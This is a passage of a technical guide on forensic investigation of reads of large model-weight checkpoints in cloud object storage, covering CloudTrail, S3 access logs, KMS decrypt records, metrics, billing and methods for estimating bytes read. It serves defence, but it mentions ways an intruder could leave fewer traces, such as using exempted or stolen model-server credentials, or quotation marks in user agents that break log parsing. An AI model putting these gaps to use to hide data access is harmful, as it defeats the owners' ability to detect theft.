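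WEKA says it designed its auditing to minimize the effect on clients, and VAST warns that recording full paths may affect performance. Their auditing guides don't include measurements, so a customer would have to run its own test.

### Managed Lustre and linked buckets

The cloud provider runs the Lustre servers in Amazon FSx for Lustre and Azure Managed Lustre. CloudTrail records administrative actions on an FSx file system, such as creating it or linking it to a bucket, and Azure's activity log does the same for Azure's service. Neither records which files people open. FSx can also send events to CloudWatch Logs, but only warnings and errors about moving data between the file system and its bucket.

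A changelog has to be set up by running commands on the metadata server, where customers of a managed service can't normally log in. A team should assume that it has no record of opens until it has opened a test file and found that open in one of the provider's logs. The team can also record opens on the compute machines, for example with Linux's audit system. Buisson objected to auditing on clients mainly because somebody has to gather the records from all the machines. An intruder with root access can also turn the auditing off.

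A managed file system linked to a bucket can show the bucket's objects as files before copying their contents. It fetches a file's contents when someone first reads the file. The bucket's log attributes that fetch to the file system's identity, so the log doesn't show who read the file.

On FSx, this identity is a role that AWS creates for the file system, whose name begins with `AWSServiceRoleForFSxS3Access`. Azure Managed Lustre requires the customer to give access to a service principal called HPC Cache Resource Provider. If the service principal reads under its own identity, the reads should be logged under its object ID. But one of the roles it needs also lets it obtain the storage account's keys, and the log entry for a read made with a key would contain no identity. A test read would show which method it uses.

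If the bucket's log shows that FSx fetched shard 12 at 3:40 a.m., a person or program probably opened the file at about that time, or ran a command to load it in advance. Later reads cause no new fetch unless the file system has released the file's contents to free space.

Companies that run Lustre themselves can connect it to an object store through its archiving feature, hierarchical storage management (HSM). A program on machines called agents copies the data, and the bucket's log shows that program's credentials. Restoring a file may also add an HSM record to Lustre's changelog, which the investigator could match by time to the fetch in the bucket's log.

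### Mounted buckets and local caches

Mountpoint for Amazon S3, Google's Cloud Storage FUSE and Microsoft's BlobFuse are programs that make a bucket look like a folder. Without a cache, opening and reading a file in that folder sends requests to the object store, which can log them like any other read. The principal in those log entries is the identity that the mounting program uses. If ten engineers share a machine and a mount, all their reads appear under the same principal, and only records on the machine can show which engineer made each read.

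These programs often fetch data before an application requests it. The log may therefore record more bytes than the application used, though all of them reached the machine.

If the machine caches shards on its disk, the first read of a shard appears in the bucket's log, but later reads may not. The mounting program may still send a metadata request to check whether the object has changed, and that request may be the only trace of a later read.

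| Where the repeated read gets the shard | Does it reach the object store's log? |
|---|---|
| Copy on a parallel file system | No |
| Linked file system that still has the contents | No |
| Linked file system that has released the contents | Yes, under the file system's identity |
| Mounted bucket without a disk cache | Yes, unless the data is still in the machine's memory |
| Mounted bucket with a disk cache | No, except perhaps a metadata request |
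| Copy on the machine's own disk | No |
| Google's Anywhere Cache | Probably |

Many jobs also copy shards to the machine's own disk before loading them. Lustre has had a built-in feature for this, the Persistent Client Cache, since version 2.13. A copy may stay on the disk after the job ends, and the machine's next user may be able to read it if the permissions allow. The disk's last-access times might help show whether anyone did, but Linux systems often update these only occasionally or not at all.

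Anywhere Cache is part of Google's storage service and keeps copies of a bucket's data on fast drives near the machines that read it. The client still sends its request to Cloud Storage, so a read from the cache should produce the usual Data Access entry if those logs are on. Google Cloud doesn't confirm this in its list of audited operations, which includes creating, pausing, resuming, updating and disabling a cache but doesn't mention reads from one. A team can check by reading a test object several times and comparing the number of log entries with the cache's own count of the data it served.

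## Why reads often go unlogged, and what evidence remains

None of the three clouds logs reads of ordinary stored objects unless the customer asks for it. AWS leaves data events out of every trail by default, and a customer who wants them has to add each type of resource separately. Data events are also missing from CloudTrail's event history, the searchable list of recent activity that every AWS account gets automatically. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains that these logs are off for every service except parts of BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. On Azure, somebody has to create a diagnostic setting before the resource log records anything. (Snowflake, a cloud database service, does keep a history of queries by default.)

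Reads often go unlogged mainly because of the volume and price of the logs. AWS describes data events as often high-volume and charges extra to log them. ramimac.me warns that they "get expensive fast" because a company pays to record them, store them, and often load them into its security monitoring system. Google's overview of its audit logs says that data access logs are off because they can be quite large, but Google still recommends turning them on where possible, partly because they help its support staff troubleshoot.

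### The price of logging one checkpoint

AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, with no free allowance. One full read of the 1 TB example checkpoint takes 119,400 requests with the standard tools, so logging it costs about $0.12.

Logging costs very little when an engineer downloads the checkpoint once. But a company that serves a model to customers loads the weights onto many machines, and loads them again whenever a machine restarts. If its model servers read the checkpoint directly from the bucket 10,000 times a day, they produce 1.194 billion events daily, which cost $1,194 to log, or about $436,000 a year.

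The cost depends heavily on how the download tool divides each shard.

| Piece size | Events per full read | Logging cost per full read | Logging cost of 10,000 loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MiB | 119,400 | $0.1194 | $1,194 |
| 16 MiB | 59,800 | $0.0598 | $598 |
| 64 MiB | 15,000 | $0.0150 | $150 |
| Whole shard | 200 | $0.0002 | $2 |

A team can therefore cut most of its logging bill by having its model servers request larger pieces, while still logging every read. However, larger pieces waste more data when a request fails, and fewer of them can download in parallel. An intruder's tool may still use small pieces, but logging one stolen copy costs only about 12 cents.

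The bill doubles if the model servers and the bucket belong to different accounts and both accounts log data events, because AWS charges each account for its own copy. The 10,000 loads would then cost $2,388 a day.

S3 server access logs are much cheaper because the customer pays only for storage. If each line takes 700 bytes, 10,000 loads add about 836 GB of logs, which cost about $19 a month to store at a typical S3 price of $0.023 per GB. Price therefore doesn't explain well why access logs are off by default. ramimac.me recommends turning them on for every bucket that isn't public, and using data events only for buckets with a reasonable volume of requests where the company wants alerts. A busy checkpoint bucket may need both, since S3 can lose access log lines.

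### Logging only the checkpoints

Customers can use rules called advanced event selectors to limit which data events a trail keeps. The selector below covers only objects under one prefix.

```json
{
  "Name": "Checkpoint access",
  "FieldSelectors": [
    { "Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"] },
    { "Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::S3::Object"] },
    { "Field": "resources.ARN",
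      "StartsWith": ["arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/run-7/"] }
  ]
}
```

Suppose training jobs in the same account also read 3 billion small images a day. Logging those reads would cost $3,000 a day, which this selector avoids. The team still pays to log the 10,000 checkpoint loads, because those are the reads it wants to record.

Limiting the trail to read events would save a little more, but it would be a mistake. The trail would miss server-side copies, because CloudTrail classes CopyObject as a write. Excluding HeadObject requests, which AWS suggests to reduce costs, would save little here. If the download tool sends one HeadObject request per shard, 10,000 loads produce 2 million requests, which cost $2 to log.

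Selectors can also filter by principal. Leaving out the model servers' role would remove nearly the whole bill. If engineers and training jobs read the checkpoint 50 times a day, logging their reads costs about $6. But this is less safe than using larger pieces, because an intruder who took over a model server or stole its credentials could then read every shard without creating a data event.

Google Cloud has a similar option to exempt principals, whose reads then don't appear in the Data Access log. A project can't turn off logging that its parent organization has turned on, but it can add exemptions. An investigator who finds no reads by an account should therefore check whether somebody exempted it. Admin Activity logs are always on and should show who changed the setting.

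### Five-minute summaries

CloudTrail can also combine data events into five-minute summaries, a feature AWS (2025) announced on 19 November 2025. This doesn't reduce the charge for recording events, because the customer must already have data events turned on, and AWS charges extra for the summaries. The company saves money later by sending the smaller summaries to its monitoring system instead of the full events.

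The summaries leave out most of what an investigator needs. The S3 samples in AWS's *Aggregating data events* count requests for each bucket, not each object. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for aggregated events*, the only statistic is the number of events, so the summaries don't include byte counts. They also count requests by bucket and by requester separately. For example, a summary of 1,000 GetObject requests might show 800 to `example-weights` and 200 to another bucket, and 950 from `train-node` and 50 from an engineer. It couldn't show whether the engineer read anything from `example-weights`.

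Aggregation does no harm if the company keeps the full events, which still go to the trail's own bucket. But a team that sees the summaries in its monitoring system might delete the originals to save on storage costs.

AWS launched automatic detection of unusual data events at the same time. It has one alert for unusual numbers of write calls and another for unusual numbers of errors, so a thief who downloads a checkpoint without causing errors won't set off either one.

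### Charges by volume at Google and Azure

Google and Azure charge for logs by size. Google's list price in 2025 was $0.50 per GiB, with the first 50 GiB per project free each month. Azure's Log Analytics charged about $2.30 per GB in its East US region, or $0.50 on a cheaper plan with limited search, which Microsoft says can be used for storage read logs.

If each log entry takes roughly 2 KB, 100,000 entries cost $0.10 on Google Cloud at $0.50 per GB, the same as on AWS, and $0.46 on Azure's standard plan. At Azure's price, logging 10,000 loads a day in 8 MiB pieces would cost about $5,500 a day. Google's command-line tool fetches each 5 GB shard in only 25 pieces, as in the earlier example, so 10,000 loads with it produce about 93 GiB of audit entries, which cost about $47 before the free allowance. Google doesn't charge separately for usage logs, but the customer pays to store them.

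### Pressure to log reads

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes widely used checklists for securing computer systems, recommends that AWS customers log object-level reads in S3. The recommendation is item 4.9 in version 6.0.0 of the CIS checklist for AWS and was item 3.9 in version 5.0.0, according to Cloudaware's *Ensure that object-level logging for read events is enabled for S3 buckets*. The item's description gives CloudTrail's default as the reason.

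The description doesn't mention cost or distinguish between buckets. ramimac.me criticizes advice to "turn it all on" for ignoring the expense and the work of using the logs. The item is easier to defend for checkpoints, because a company can store its weights in a few buckets and pay to log those without logging every read of its training data.

Microsoft changed a similar default after an intrusion in 2023. That May, intruders whom Microsoft traced to China began reading email at about 25 organizations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June by searching a log of email access that Microsoft then offered only to premium-tier customers. In July, Microsoft promised to give standard customers this log and more than 30 other kinds of log data at no extra charge. It also doubled the default retention period to 180 days.

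This shows that a provider can turn a paid record of reads into a standard one after a serious breach. Doing the same for object storage would be harder because of the volume of reads, but Exchange saves space by combining them, and can write one record listing several messages that somebody opens within two minutes. An object store could similarly write one record per principal and object every few minutes, with the total bytes read. On S3, a full read of the checkpoint would then take a few hundred records instead of 119,400, and investigators would lose little they need.

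### What remains when logging was off

The table ranks the remaining evidence by how much it can prove about a read.

| Record | Identifies the object? | Identifies the principal? | Gives bytes? | Does it exist by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS decrypt records, without S3 Bucket Keys | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the customer chose KMS encryption |
| Download histories on client machines | Often | The machine's user account | Sometimes | Depends on the tool |
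| AWS KMS decrypt records, with S3 Bucket Keys | No, only the bucket | Usually | No | Only if the customer chose KMS encryption |
| Storage metrics | No | No | Only a total | On Google Cloud and Azure, but not S3 |
| Billing records | No | No | Only a total | Yes, with varying detail |

### How KMS records a read

AWS Key Management Service (KMS) stores encryption keys and controls who can use them. When a customer uses it to encrypt an S3 object, S3 encrypts the contents with a data key, then stores an encrypted copy of that data key beside the object. AWS describes what happens when somebody reads the object:

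1. S3 sends the encrypted data key to KMS in a Decrypt request.
2. KMS decrypts the data key and returns it to S3.
3. S3 uses the data key to decrypt the contents, then removes the key from memory as soon as possible.

The reader needs permission to use the KMS key. CloudTrail treats the Decrypt request as a management event, so it can record this step even if data events are off. For one piece of shard 12, the main fields would look roughly like this, with invented values:

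```json
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/train-node/session-a"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-08-14T02:11:07Z",
  "eventSource": "kms.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "Decrypt",
  "requestParameters": {
    "encryptionContext": {
      "aws:s3:arn": "arn:aws:s3:::example-weights/run-7/step-40000/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors"
    }
  },
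  "managementEvent": true
}
```

The encryption context is a label that S3 supplies when it encrypts an object and must supply again to decrypt it. By default, the label contains the object's full name, so the investigator learns both the principal and the shard. The same should be true of a server-side copy, because S3 has to decrypt the source. If the reader belongs to another account, AWS logs a successful Decrypt in both the reader's account and the key owner's.

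AWS's *Reduce encryption costs by using Amazon S3 Bucket Keys on existing objects* describes how Simon Data, a marketing data company, used Decrypt events to find recently read objects so that it could lower its KMS bill. It applied the method to hundreds of millions of files. The published query searches for the event source `SSE-KMS.amazonaws.com`, but the correct value is `kms.amazonaws.com`, so an investigator who copied the query unchanged would probably get no results.

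The version below uses the CloudTrail table from the earlier S3 query and assumes that the trail includes management events.

```sql
SELECT useridentity.arn AS principal,
       json_extract_scalar(requestparameters,
         '$.encryptionContext.aws:s3:arn') AS s3_resource,
       COUNT(DISTINCT requestid) AS decrypt_requests,
       MIN(eventtime) AS first_seen,
       MAX(eventtime) AS last_seen
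FROM cloudtrail_s3_events
WHERE account = '111122223333'
  AND region = 'us-east-1'
  AND timestamp BETWEEN '2026/08/14' AND '2026/08/15'
  AND eventsource = 'kms.amazonaws.com'
  AND eventname = 'Decrypt'
  AND errorcode IS NULL
GROUP BY 1, 2;
```

A Decrypt record doesn't include how many bytes S3 sent. Without Bucket Keys, S3 calls KMS for every request, so the number of records can give a rough idea of how much it sent. A full read of shard 12 in 8 MiB pieces should produce 597 Decrypt records. As with the S3 logs, the count can't show which pieces the reader received.

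Some Decrypt records don't come from reads. A multipart upload requires permission to decrypt as well as to encrypt, so saving a large shard may produce them. The investigator should compare the times of the records with the time the shard first appeared in the bucket. Metadata requests might also produce Decrypt records, because S3 encrypts the checksums it stores with these objects. The IP address in the record may not help identify the requester, because S3 made the call to KMS.

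### When the KMS records are missing

Many buckets have no such records. S3 has encrypted all new objects automatically since 5 January 2023, but by default it manages the keys itself and doesn't use the customer's KMS. The records can exist only if the customer chose KMS encryption before the theft.

Customers also exclude KMS events from their trails to save money. AWS's *Logging management events* explains that encryption, decryption and data key requests make up more than 99 percent of KMS events. The first copy of management events in each Region is free, but additional copies cost $2.00 per 100,000 events. A second trail that recorded the Decrypt events from 10,000 loads a day without Bucket Keys would cost $23,880 a day.

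Excluding KMS events leaves a `PutEventSelectors` record in which `ExcludeManagementEventSources` contains `kms.amazonaws.com`. An investigator should also check whether the trail records only write events, because CloudTrail classes Decrypt as a read. Excluded events are missing from the trail, but an investigator who acts quickly may find them in CloudTrail's event history, which covers the last 90 days of management events regardless of trail settings.

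KMS records, which ramimac.me suggests as an alternative to data events, are expensive for checkpoints. At KMS's usual price of $0.03 per 10,000 requests, 10,000 loads would cost $3,582 a day, three times as much as logging data events. The records would also lack byte counts. They are more useful as evidence when a company already used KMS for another reason.

### What S3 Bucket Keys remove

AWS introduced S3 Bucket Keys in 2020 to reduce these charges. KMS generates a key for the bucket, which S3 keeps for a limited time and uses to handle the data keys of many objects. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* says this can cut KMS request costs by up to 99 percent.

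Using a bucket-level key also removes most of the evidence. The encryption context contains only the bucket's ARN, `arn:aws:s3:::example-weights` in our example. Later reads that use the same key don't contact KMS, so one Decrypt record might represent a single metadata request or the theft of all 200 shards.

S3 still fetches a bucket-level key at least once for each requester. It counts callers as different requesters if they use different roles or accounts, or the same role with different session policies. If an intruder reads the checkpoint with a role that doesn't normally use the bucket, that role should appear in a KMS record. If the intruder steals the `train-node` credentials, there may be no such record, because AWS lets sessions of the same role share a bucket-level key when their policies match.

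Turning on Bucket Keys doesn't change existing objects, so a bucket may contain old checkpoints whose reads still leave records naming the object, and new ones whose reads don't. A metadata request for each shard will show whether it uses a Bucket Key. In AWS's example, the response includes `BucketKeyEnabled: true` for an object that does and omits the field for one that doesn't.

### Key records at Google and Azure

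On Google Cloud and Azure, the key service is less useful for identifying a reader. Google Cloud Storage can encrypt objects with a customer's own key in Cloud KMS, but it uses the key through a service agent, an account that Google creates for the storage service. A Cloud KMS log entry would identify that agent, not the person or job that requested the object. These entries are also Data Access logs, which are off by default, so a company that didn't log its storage reads may not have logged its key use either.

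Azure can protect a storage account with a key in Azure Key Vault, which protects another key that covers the account's data. The storage account reaches the vault with its own managed identity, so a Key Vault record can show that the account used its key, but not who read a particular blob. Key Vault logging also requires a diagnostic setting.

### Histories on client machines

The machine that downloaded the weights may have a better record than the cloud does. AzCopy writes a log file for each job by default, usually in a folder called `.azcopy`, and Google's command-line tools save logs of recent commands. These logs can include the bucket, the object names, the time and any errors. The AWS command-line tool keeps a history only if the user has turned it on. Otherwise, the investigator may have to rely on the shell history, which lists the commands the user typed.

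A machine's shell history might contain `aws s3 cp --recursive s3://example-weights/run-7/ .`, which gives the prefix but not the individual shards. The history may not show when the command ran, and it doesn't show whether the download finished. Shards found on the machine are stronger evidence. If a file there has the same size and hash as shard 12, the whole shard reached that machine, even if no log recorded the transfer.

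This evidence is useful only if investigators have the machine used for the download. An intruder who downloaded the checkpoint directly to their own computer would leave no history on the company's machines, and one who used a company machine could delete the files and logs afterwards. Finding no history is therefore weak evidence that no download took place.

### Request and byte metrics

Cloud providers also count requests and bytes to monitor performance. These counts never identify an object or a principal, but they can show when an unusually large read took place.

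| | Automatic | Opt-in | Read totals can be divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 | Daily storage size and number of objects | Requests and bytes downloaded, each minute | Bucket, or a filter such as a prefix |
| Google Cloud Storage | Requests and bytes sent | None needed for these totals | Bucket and type of request |
| Azure Blob Storage | Requests and bytes sent, each minute | None needed for these totals | Storage account, operation and sign-in method |

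S3's automatic storage metrics don't reveal reads, because reading an object doesn't change its size. Request metrics can help, but only if the team turned them on before the theft. If the bucket also contains other data, the metrics need a filter for the checkpoint prefix.

Azure's metrics give more detail about how clients signed in, because they divide the totals by authentication type, such as account key, SAS or OAuth. If a storage account normally receives only OAuth reads, but its metrics show 1 TB of `GetBlob` traffic with SAS authentication between 2 and 3 a.m., this suggests that somebody used a signed link to read about as much data as the checkpoint contains. The metrics don't identify the link or the files. The total also includes transfers to other Azure services, so it can't show that the data left Azure.

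Metrics are most useful for a bucket that is rarely read. If a bucket holds one old checkpoint and normally has no reads, a sudden terabyte of downloads is strong evidence that somebody took most or all of it. In a bucket with 10,000 loads a day, the same theft would add only 0.01 percent to the traffic and would be impossible to see.

### Billing records

Billing records have even less detail, but they exist because the provider has to charge the customer. AWS's usage reports can break down S3 activity by hour, bucket and operation, so they can confirm that GetObject requests occurred even if the company had no logs or request metrics. Azure's usage details are usually broken down by day and storage account. Google's standard billing export groups usage by project and type of charge, so it may not identify the bucket.

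Billing records can show what kind of destination data went to, which the metrics don't. AWS uses different charge types for data sent to the internet, to another Region and to machines in the same Region. If only a training cluster should read a bucket, a terabyte charged as internet transfer would be alarming. But an intruder who copied the weights to a virtual machine in the same Region would avoid the internet charge on the bucket's bill. Any later upload from that machine would appear under the machine's own network charges, mixed with its other traffic.

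## From log entries to a list of objects read

If the company logged its reads, the investigator may have too many records. A bucket that serves 10,000 checkpoint loads a day can produce over a billion log entries in that day. The company needs to reduce these to a short list of which shards each session read, and which version and how much of each shard it got. The order of the steps matters because an entry lost or counted twice at the start changes every later total.

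### Preserving and verifying the logs

The first step is to stop the company's own systems from deleting evidence. Yelp's *S3 server access logs at scale* (2025) describes a daily job that converts the previous day's access log lines into a compact format, then tags the original files for automatic deletion. The job doesn't wait for log lines that arrive late. At a company with a similar system, the converted logs may lack some reads, and the original files may be deleted within days. The investigator should suspend the deletion rule, then copy the originals to an account that the intruder can't reach.

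Copying the logs again about ten days later is worthwhile because some lines arrive late. Yelp found that less than 0.001 percent of lines arrived more than a couple of days late, but some took nine days. One full read of the example checkpoint produces 119,400 lines, so at that rate roughly one might be missing from the first copy. Older logs may need restoring before anyone can search them, since AWS suggests moving CloudTrail files to archive storage after 180 days.

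CloudTrail files can be checked for tampering if the customer turned on integrity validation before the theft. Every hour, CloudTrail delivers a digest file that lists the hour's log files with a SHA-256 hash of each, and signs the digest. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains that the signed text also includes the previous digest's signature. The digests therefore form a chain, and an intruder who changes or removes one breaks the chain at the next. The check starts with the digest and then moves to the log files it lists. AWS's command-line tool does both:

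```
aws cloudtrail validate-logs
  --trail-arn arn:aws:cloudtrail:us-east-1:111122223333:trail/example
  --start-time 2026-08-14T00:00:00Z
  --end-time 2026-08-15T00:00:00Z
  --verbose
```

Without `--verbose`, the command lists only the files that fail, according to AWS. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* notes that the command checks files where CloudTrail delivered them, so the investigator should run it before moving anything. The digest's signature is stored in its object metadata, not in the file itself, so a copy that drops the metadata also loses the signature.

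A successful check shows that nobody altered the files after delivery, but not that CloudTrail recorded every read. S3 access logs have no such signatures, so the best available step is to hash each file when collecting it. The hashes can reveal later changes but not earlier ones.

### One schema and one clock

The investigator next loads every log into one table, with columns such as request ID, start, end, principal, session, operation, key, version, status, bytes sent and object size. They should also keep the original text of each entry, because errors in the conversion can hide reads.

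The S3 access log is the riskiest to convert. Investigators usually split its lines into fields with a text pattern, but Yelp found that S3 doesn't escape quotation marks in the request address, the referring page or the user agent. A stray quotation mark can break the pattern, and the query then returns an empty row. Yelp saw this in ordinary hostile web traffic, but an intruder could cause it deliberately by putting a quotation mark in the user agent. The intruder's reads would then be in the log but missing from the search results.

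Yelp solves this by making the later fields optional, so the request ID and key are still captured when the rest of the line doesn't match. But the byte count comes after the request address, so an investigator still has to recover it from the original line. Counting the empty rows shows how many lines need this treatment.

The pattern in AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* has a different weakness. It requires all 27 fields, and AWS added the last one in February 2026, so the pattern would probably reject every earlier line. Access logs sent to CloudWatch as JSON avoid both problems.

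Keys and principals may need conversion too. Yelp found that the access log encodes most keys twice. A file named `epoch=3-step=40000.ckpt` would probably appear with `%253D` in place of each equals sign, so a search for the plain name would find nothing. The log encodes keys only once for lifecycle operations, which S3 performs under the customer's rules for old objects. Decoding these keys twice can produce the name of a different object.

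For a request from another account, the access log may show the requester as a long account identifier, while CloudTrail shows the role. The sample record in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* includes a role but no session. An investigator would have to match the request IDs in such a log with those in CloudTrail to separate sessions.

AWS puts a hyphen in the bytes-sent field when the value is zero, but a hyphen in any field can also mean that the value is unknown. If the entry for a successful read of a 5 GB shard has a hyphen in that field, the investigator should treat the number of bytes sent as unknown and look for it in CloudTrail.

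The main cloud logs all use UTC, but some record when a request arrived and others when it finished. The table shows how to work out both times.

| Log | Time recorded | Start of request | End of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 server access log | Arrival | Time recorded | Add the total time |
| CloudTrail | Finish | From the matching access log line | Time recorded |
| Google Cloud usage log | Finish | Subtract the time taken | Time recorded |
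| Azure resource log | Arrival | Time recorded | Add the duration |

A parallel file system timestamps events using its own servers' clocks, which may be wrong. An event that appears in both its log and the bucket's log can show how far apart the clocks are. For example, if the bucket's log records the copying process fetching shard 12 at 02:11:07 and the Lustre changelog records it creating the file at 02:13:07, the Lustre clock is probably about two minutes fast.

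### Removing duplicates but keeping retries

The same request can appear more than once in the combined table. S3 occasionally delivers an access log line twice, two trails may record the same event, and CloudTrail may send copies of one event to both the requester's account and the bucket owner's. CloudTrail and the access log can also each correctly record the same request, and the investigator should then merge the two entries to keep the details from each.

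Two log entries with the same key, size and second may be a request and its retry rather than one request logged twice. The retry may have delivered data, so a match on these fields doesn't justify deleting an entry. The request ID distinguishes the two cases, since only duplicate entries share one.

The request ID alone isn't enough to identify duplicates, because the two records of an S3 copy probably share an ID, as do the three entries for a copy on Azure. Some background jobs also use one ID for many objects. A safer rule is to treat two entries from the same log as duplicates only if they have the same request ID, operation, bucket and key.

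An investigation would need to change Yelp's method. Yelp's insertion query skips any line whose request ID is already in the table, so that a failed job can be rerun safely. The query would still insert both copies of a duplicated line if they arrived in the same batch. It would also skip the later of the two records of a server-side copy if they arrived in different batches, and the skipped record might be the record of the read.

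### Separating reads from other requests

The investigator can now sort the requests by what they returned. The operation names below cover the usual cases.

| | CloudTrail | S3 access log | Google audit log | Azure resource log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | `ListObjects` | `REST.GET.BUCKET` | `storage.objects.list` | `ListBlobs` |
| Metadata request | `HeadObject` | `REST.HEAD.OBJECT` | `storage.objects.get` | `GetBlobProperties` |
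| Read | `GetObject` | `REST.GET.OBJECT` | `storage.objects.get` | `GetBlob`, `ReadFile` |
| Server-side copy | `CopyObject`, `UploadPartCopy` | `REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET` | `storage.objects.get` with a destination | `CopyBlob`, or `GetBlob` from an Azure address |

On Google Cloud, separating reads from metadata requests requires the usage log. On S3, a bucket can also serve its objects as a website, and the access log records those reads as `WEBSITE.GET.OBJECT`, which a search for `REST.GET.OBJECT` would miss.

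The status code separates successful requests from failed ones, but keeping only status 200 can miss successful reads. One query in AWS's guide uses this filter to find a bucket's most-read objects. Standard tools download large shards in ranges, which have status 206, so a stolen checkpoint could be missing from the results.

Other queries in the guide also accept 304 as a success. This status means the client asked for the object only if it had changed, and it hadn't. The response contains no part of the shard, so it doesn't count as a read. But a client normally asks this way because it already has a copy, so the investigator should look for an earlier download.

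Refused requests belong in a separate list because they returned none of the object's data. They can still show what an intruder was looking for, and a refusal followed by a permission change and a successful read may show how the intruder gained access.

### Finding the version under each key

If a training run keeps replacing its weights under a fixed key such as `latest/`, the investigator has to work out which version each reader got. Azure's `etag` field identifies the version, but on S3 the investigator usually has to determine it from other records.

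An S3 inventory report lists the objects in a bucket with their sizes, and their version IDs if the customer chose to include them. AWS produces these reports daily or weekly, so a shard that a job wrote and replaced between two reports may appear in neither.

The journal table in S3 Metadata, an optional AWS feature, has finer detail. It records each upload, update and deletion with the time, size, version ID and an identifier for the contents. It also gives the AWS account or service that made the change, but not the individual user or role. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 3* describes how to use the journal to track changes. The journal doesn't record reads, and it covers only changes made after the customer set it up. The customer may also have set it to delete old records automatically. According to AWS, some values can be missing if somebody replaced or deleted an object before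 S3 Metadata could retrieve its details.

AWS publishes a query that combines the journal with an inventory to find the latest state of each object. For an investigation, the query has to exclude changes made after the read. Otherwise, it would match a read from August to weights uploaded in September.

A list of writes in time order shows when each version of an object was current. Suppose a training job uploaded version A of `latest/model-00012-of-00200.safetensors` at 01:50 and version B at 02:12, and someone downloaded the file in pieces between 02:11 and 02:13. The first 300 pieces might come from version A and the other 297 from version B. The pieces would total 5 GB, but the reader would not have a complete copy of either version. The investigator therefore has to add up the bytes for each version separately.

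### How much of an object was read

Once the table contains one row for each successful read, the investigator groups the rows by principal, session, object and version. The next calculation depends on whether the log includes byte ranges.

If it does, as on Azure, the distinct bytes are the union of the ranges. Three requests might have these ranges:

```
bytes=0-8388607
bytes=4194304-12582911
bytes=8388608-16777215
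```

Each range covers 8,388,608 bytes, so the sum is 25,165,824. But the middle range lies within the other two combined, so the union is 0 to 16,777,215, or 16,777,216 bytes. For a longer list, an analyst can find the size of the union by sorting the ranges by starting position, merging any that overlap or touch, and adding the lengths of the resulting blocks. The gaps between blocks show which parts of the shard the session is not known to have read. Comparing the gaps with the shard's header could also show which layers are missing.

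If the response was smaller than the range, the investigator should shorten the range from its end to match, since the server sends the bytes in order. A successful `GetBlob` entry without a range normally records a request for the whole object.

On S3, only the response sizes are available. Let *S* be the size of the object, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ the sizes of the responses, and *D* the number of distinct bytes received. Then:

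max(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ) ≤ *D* ≤ min(*S*, *b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ)

The lower bound holds because a single response doesn't repeat any part of the object. It is exact if every other request fetched only bytes from that response's range. The upper bound is exact if no two responses overlapped, and *D* can't exceed *S* because the object has only *S* bytes. If one response contained the whole object, the two bounds are equal and the log shows a full read.

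The sum alone can be badly wrong. Suppose a session fetches 500 different 8 MiB pieces of shard 12, then loses its progress and fetches 97 of them again. The log has 597 successful requests, as it would for a full read, and the sum is 5,007,998,976 bytes, slightly more than the shard's size. But the session received only 4,194,304,000 distinct bytes, or 84 percent of the shard. Capping the sum at *S* hides the excess, so the result looks even more like a full read.

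The query below calculates both bounds for each session and object. It assumes that the earlier steps have produced a table called `object_reads`.

```sql
SELECT principal, session_id, object_key, version_id,
       MAX(object_size) AS object_size,
       MAX(bytes_sent) AS lower_bound,
       LEAST(MAX(object_size), SUM(bytes_sent)) AS upper_bound,
       COUNT(*) AS requests,
       COUNT(*) - COUNT(bytes_sent) AS unknown_sizes,
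       COUNT_IF(bytes_sent = MOD(object_size, 8388608))
         AS final_pieces
FROM object_reads
GROUP BY 1, 2, 3, 4;
```

The calculated upper bound may be too low if the log is missing some requests or if `unknown_sizes` is above zero. The lower bound still holds when requests are missing, but it can be too high if the server sent data that never arrived.

The investigator should also calculate the bounds for all of a principal's sessions together. Temporary credentials expire, so a long download may continue in a new session. A job on 64 machines may also have each machine read a different part of a shard. Each session then looks like a partial read, even if the sessions together downloaded everything.

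### A session that read most of a checkpoint

The example checkpoint has 200 shards of 5 GB each. One session made 597 requests for each of 150 shards and 300 requests for each of 30 more. For the last 20 shards, it made only metadata requests. The S3 logs give these totals:

| Shards | Responses per shard | Bytes sent per shard | Lower bound for the group | Upper bound for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
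| 1–150 | 596 of 8 MiB and one of 389,632 bytes | 5,000,000,000 | 1,258,291,200 | 750,000,000,000 |
| 151–180 | 300 of 8 MiB | 2,516,582,400 | 251,658,240 | 75,497,472,000 |
| 181–200 | Metadata only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1,509,949,440 | 825,497,472,000 |

The session therefore received between about 1.5 GB and 825.5 GB of distinct data. The investigator needs other evidence to narrow this range.

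Each of the first 150 shards has 596 full-size responses and exactly one smaller response, which is the size of the last piece in a full pass. These sizes match a single complete pass with no repeats. The small response is the most useful evidence, because a second pass would normally produce another of the same size.

This doesn't prove that the session read every byte. A program could fetch the first piece 596 times and then the last 389,632 bytes, and the S3 logs would contain the same sizes. Finding the pattern on all 150 shards adds less evidence than 150 independent observations would, because one program probably made all the requests and would behave the same way each time. The evidence is stronger when shards vary in size, as real ones often do. Each shard then has a different final piece, and a program that requested the right remainder every time was probably dividing up whole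 files.

The investigator can test this explanation by downloading a shard with the tool named in the user agent and comparing the new log entries with the original ones. If the sizes match and appear in roughly the same order, a full read is by far the most likely explanation. The main innocent alternative is software that rereads one range on purpose, such as a speed test, and the software's owner should be able to confirm that.

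The logs contain no final piece for shards 151 to 180, so there is no evidence that the session reached the end of any of them. It received at most 50.3 percent of each shard. All 30 shards also have exactly 300 requests each. A network failure would normally stop different downloads at different points, so the identical counts look more like the result of a program set to take about half of every file.

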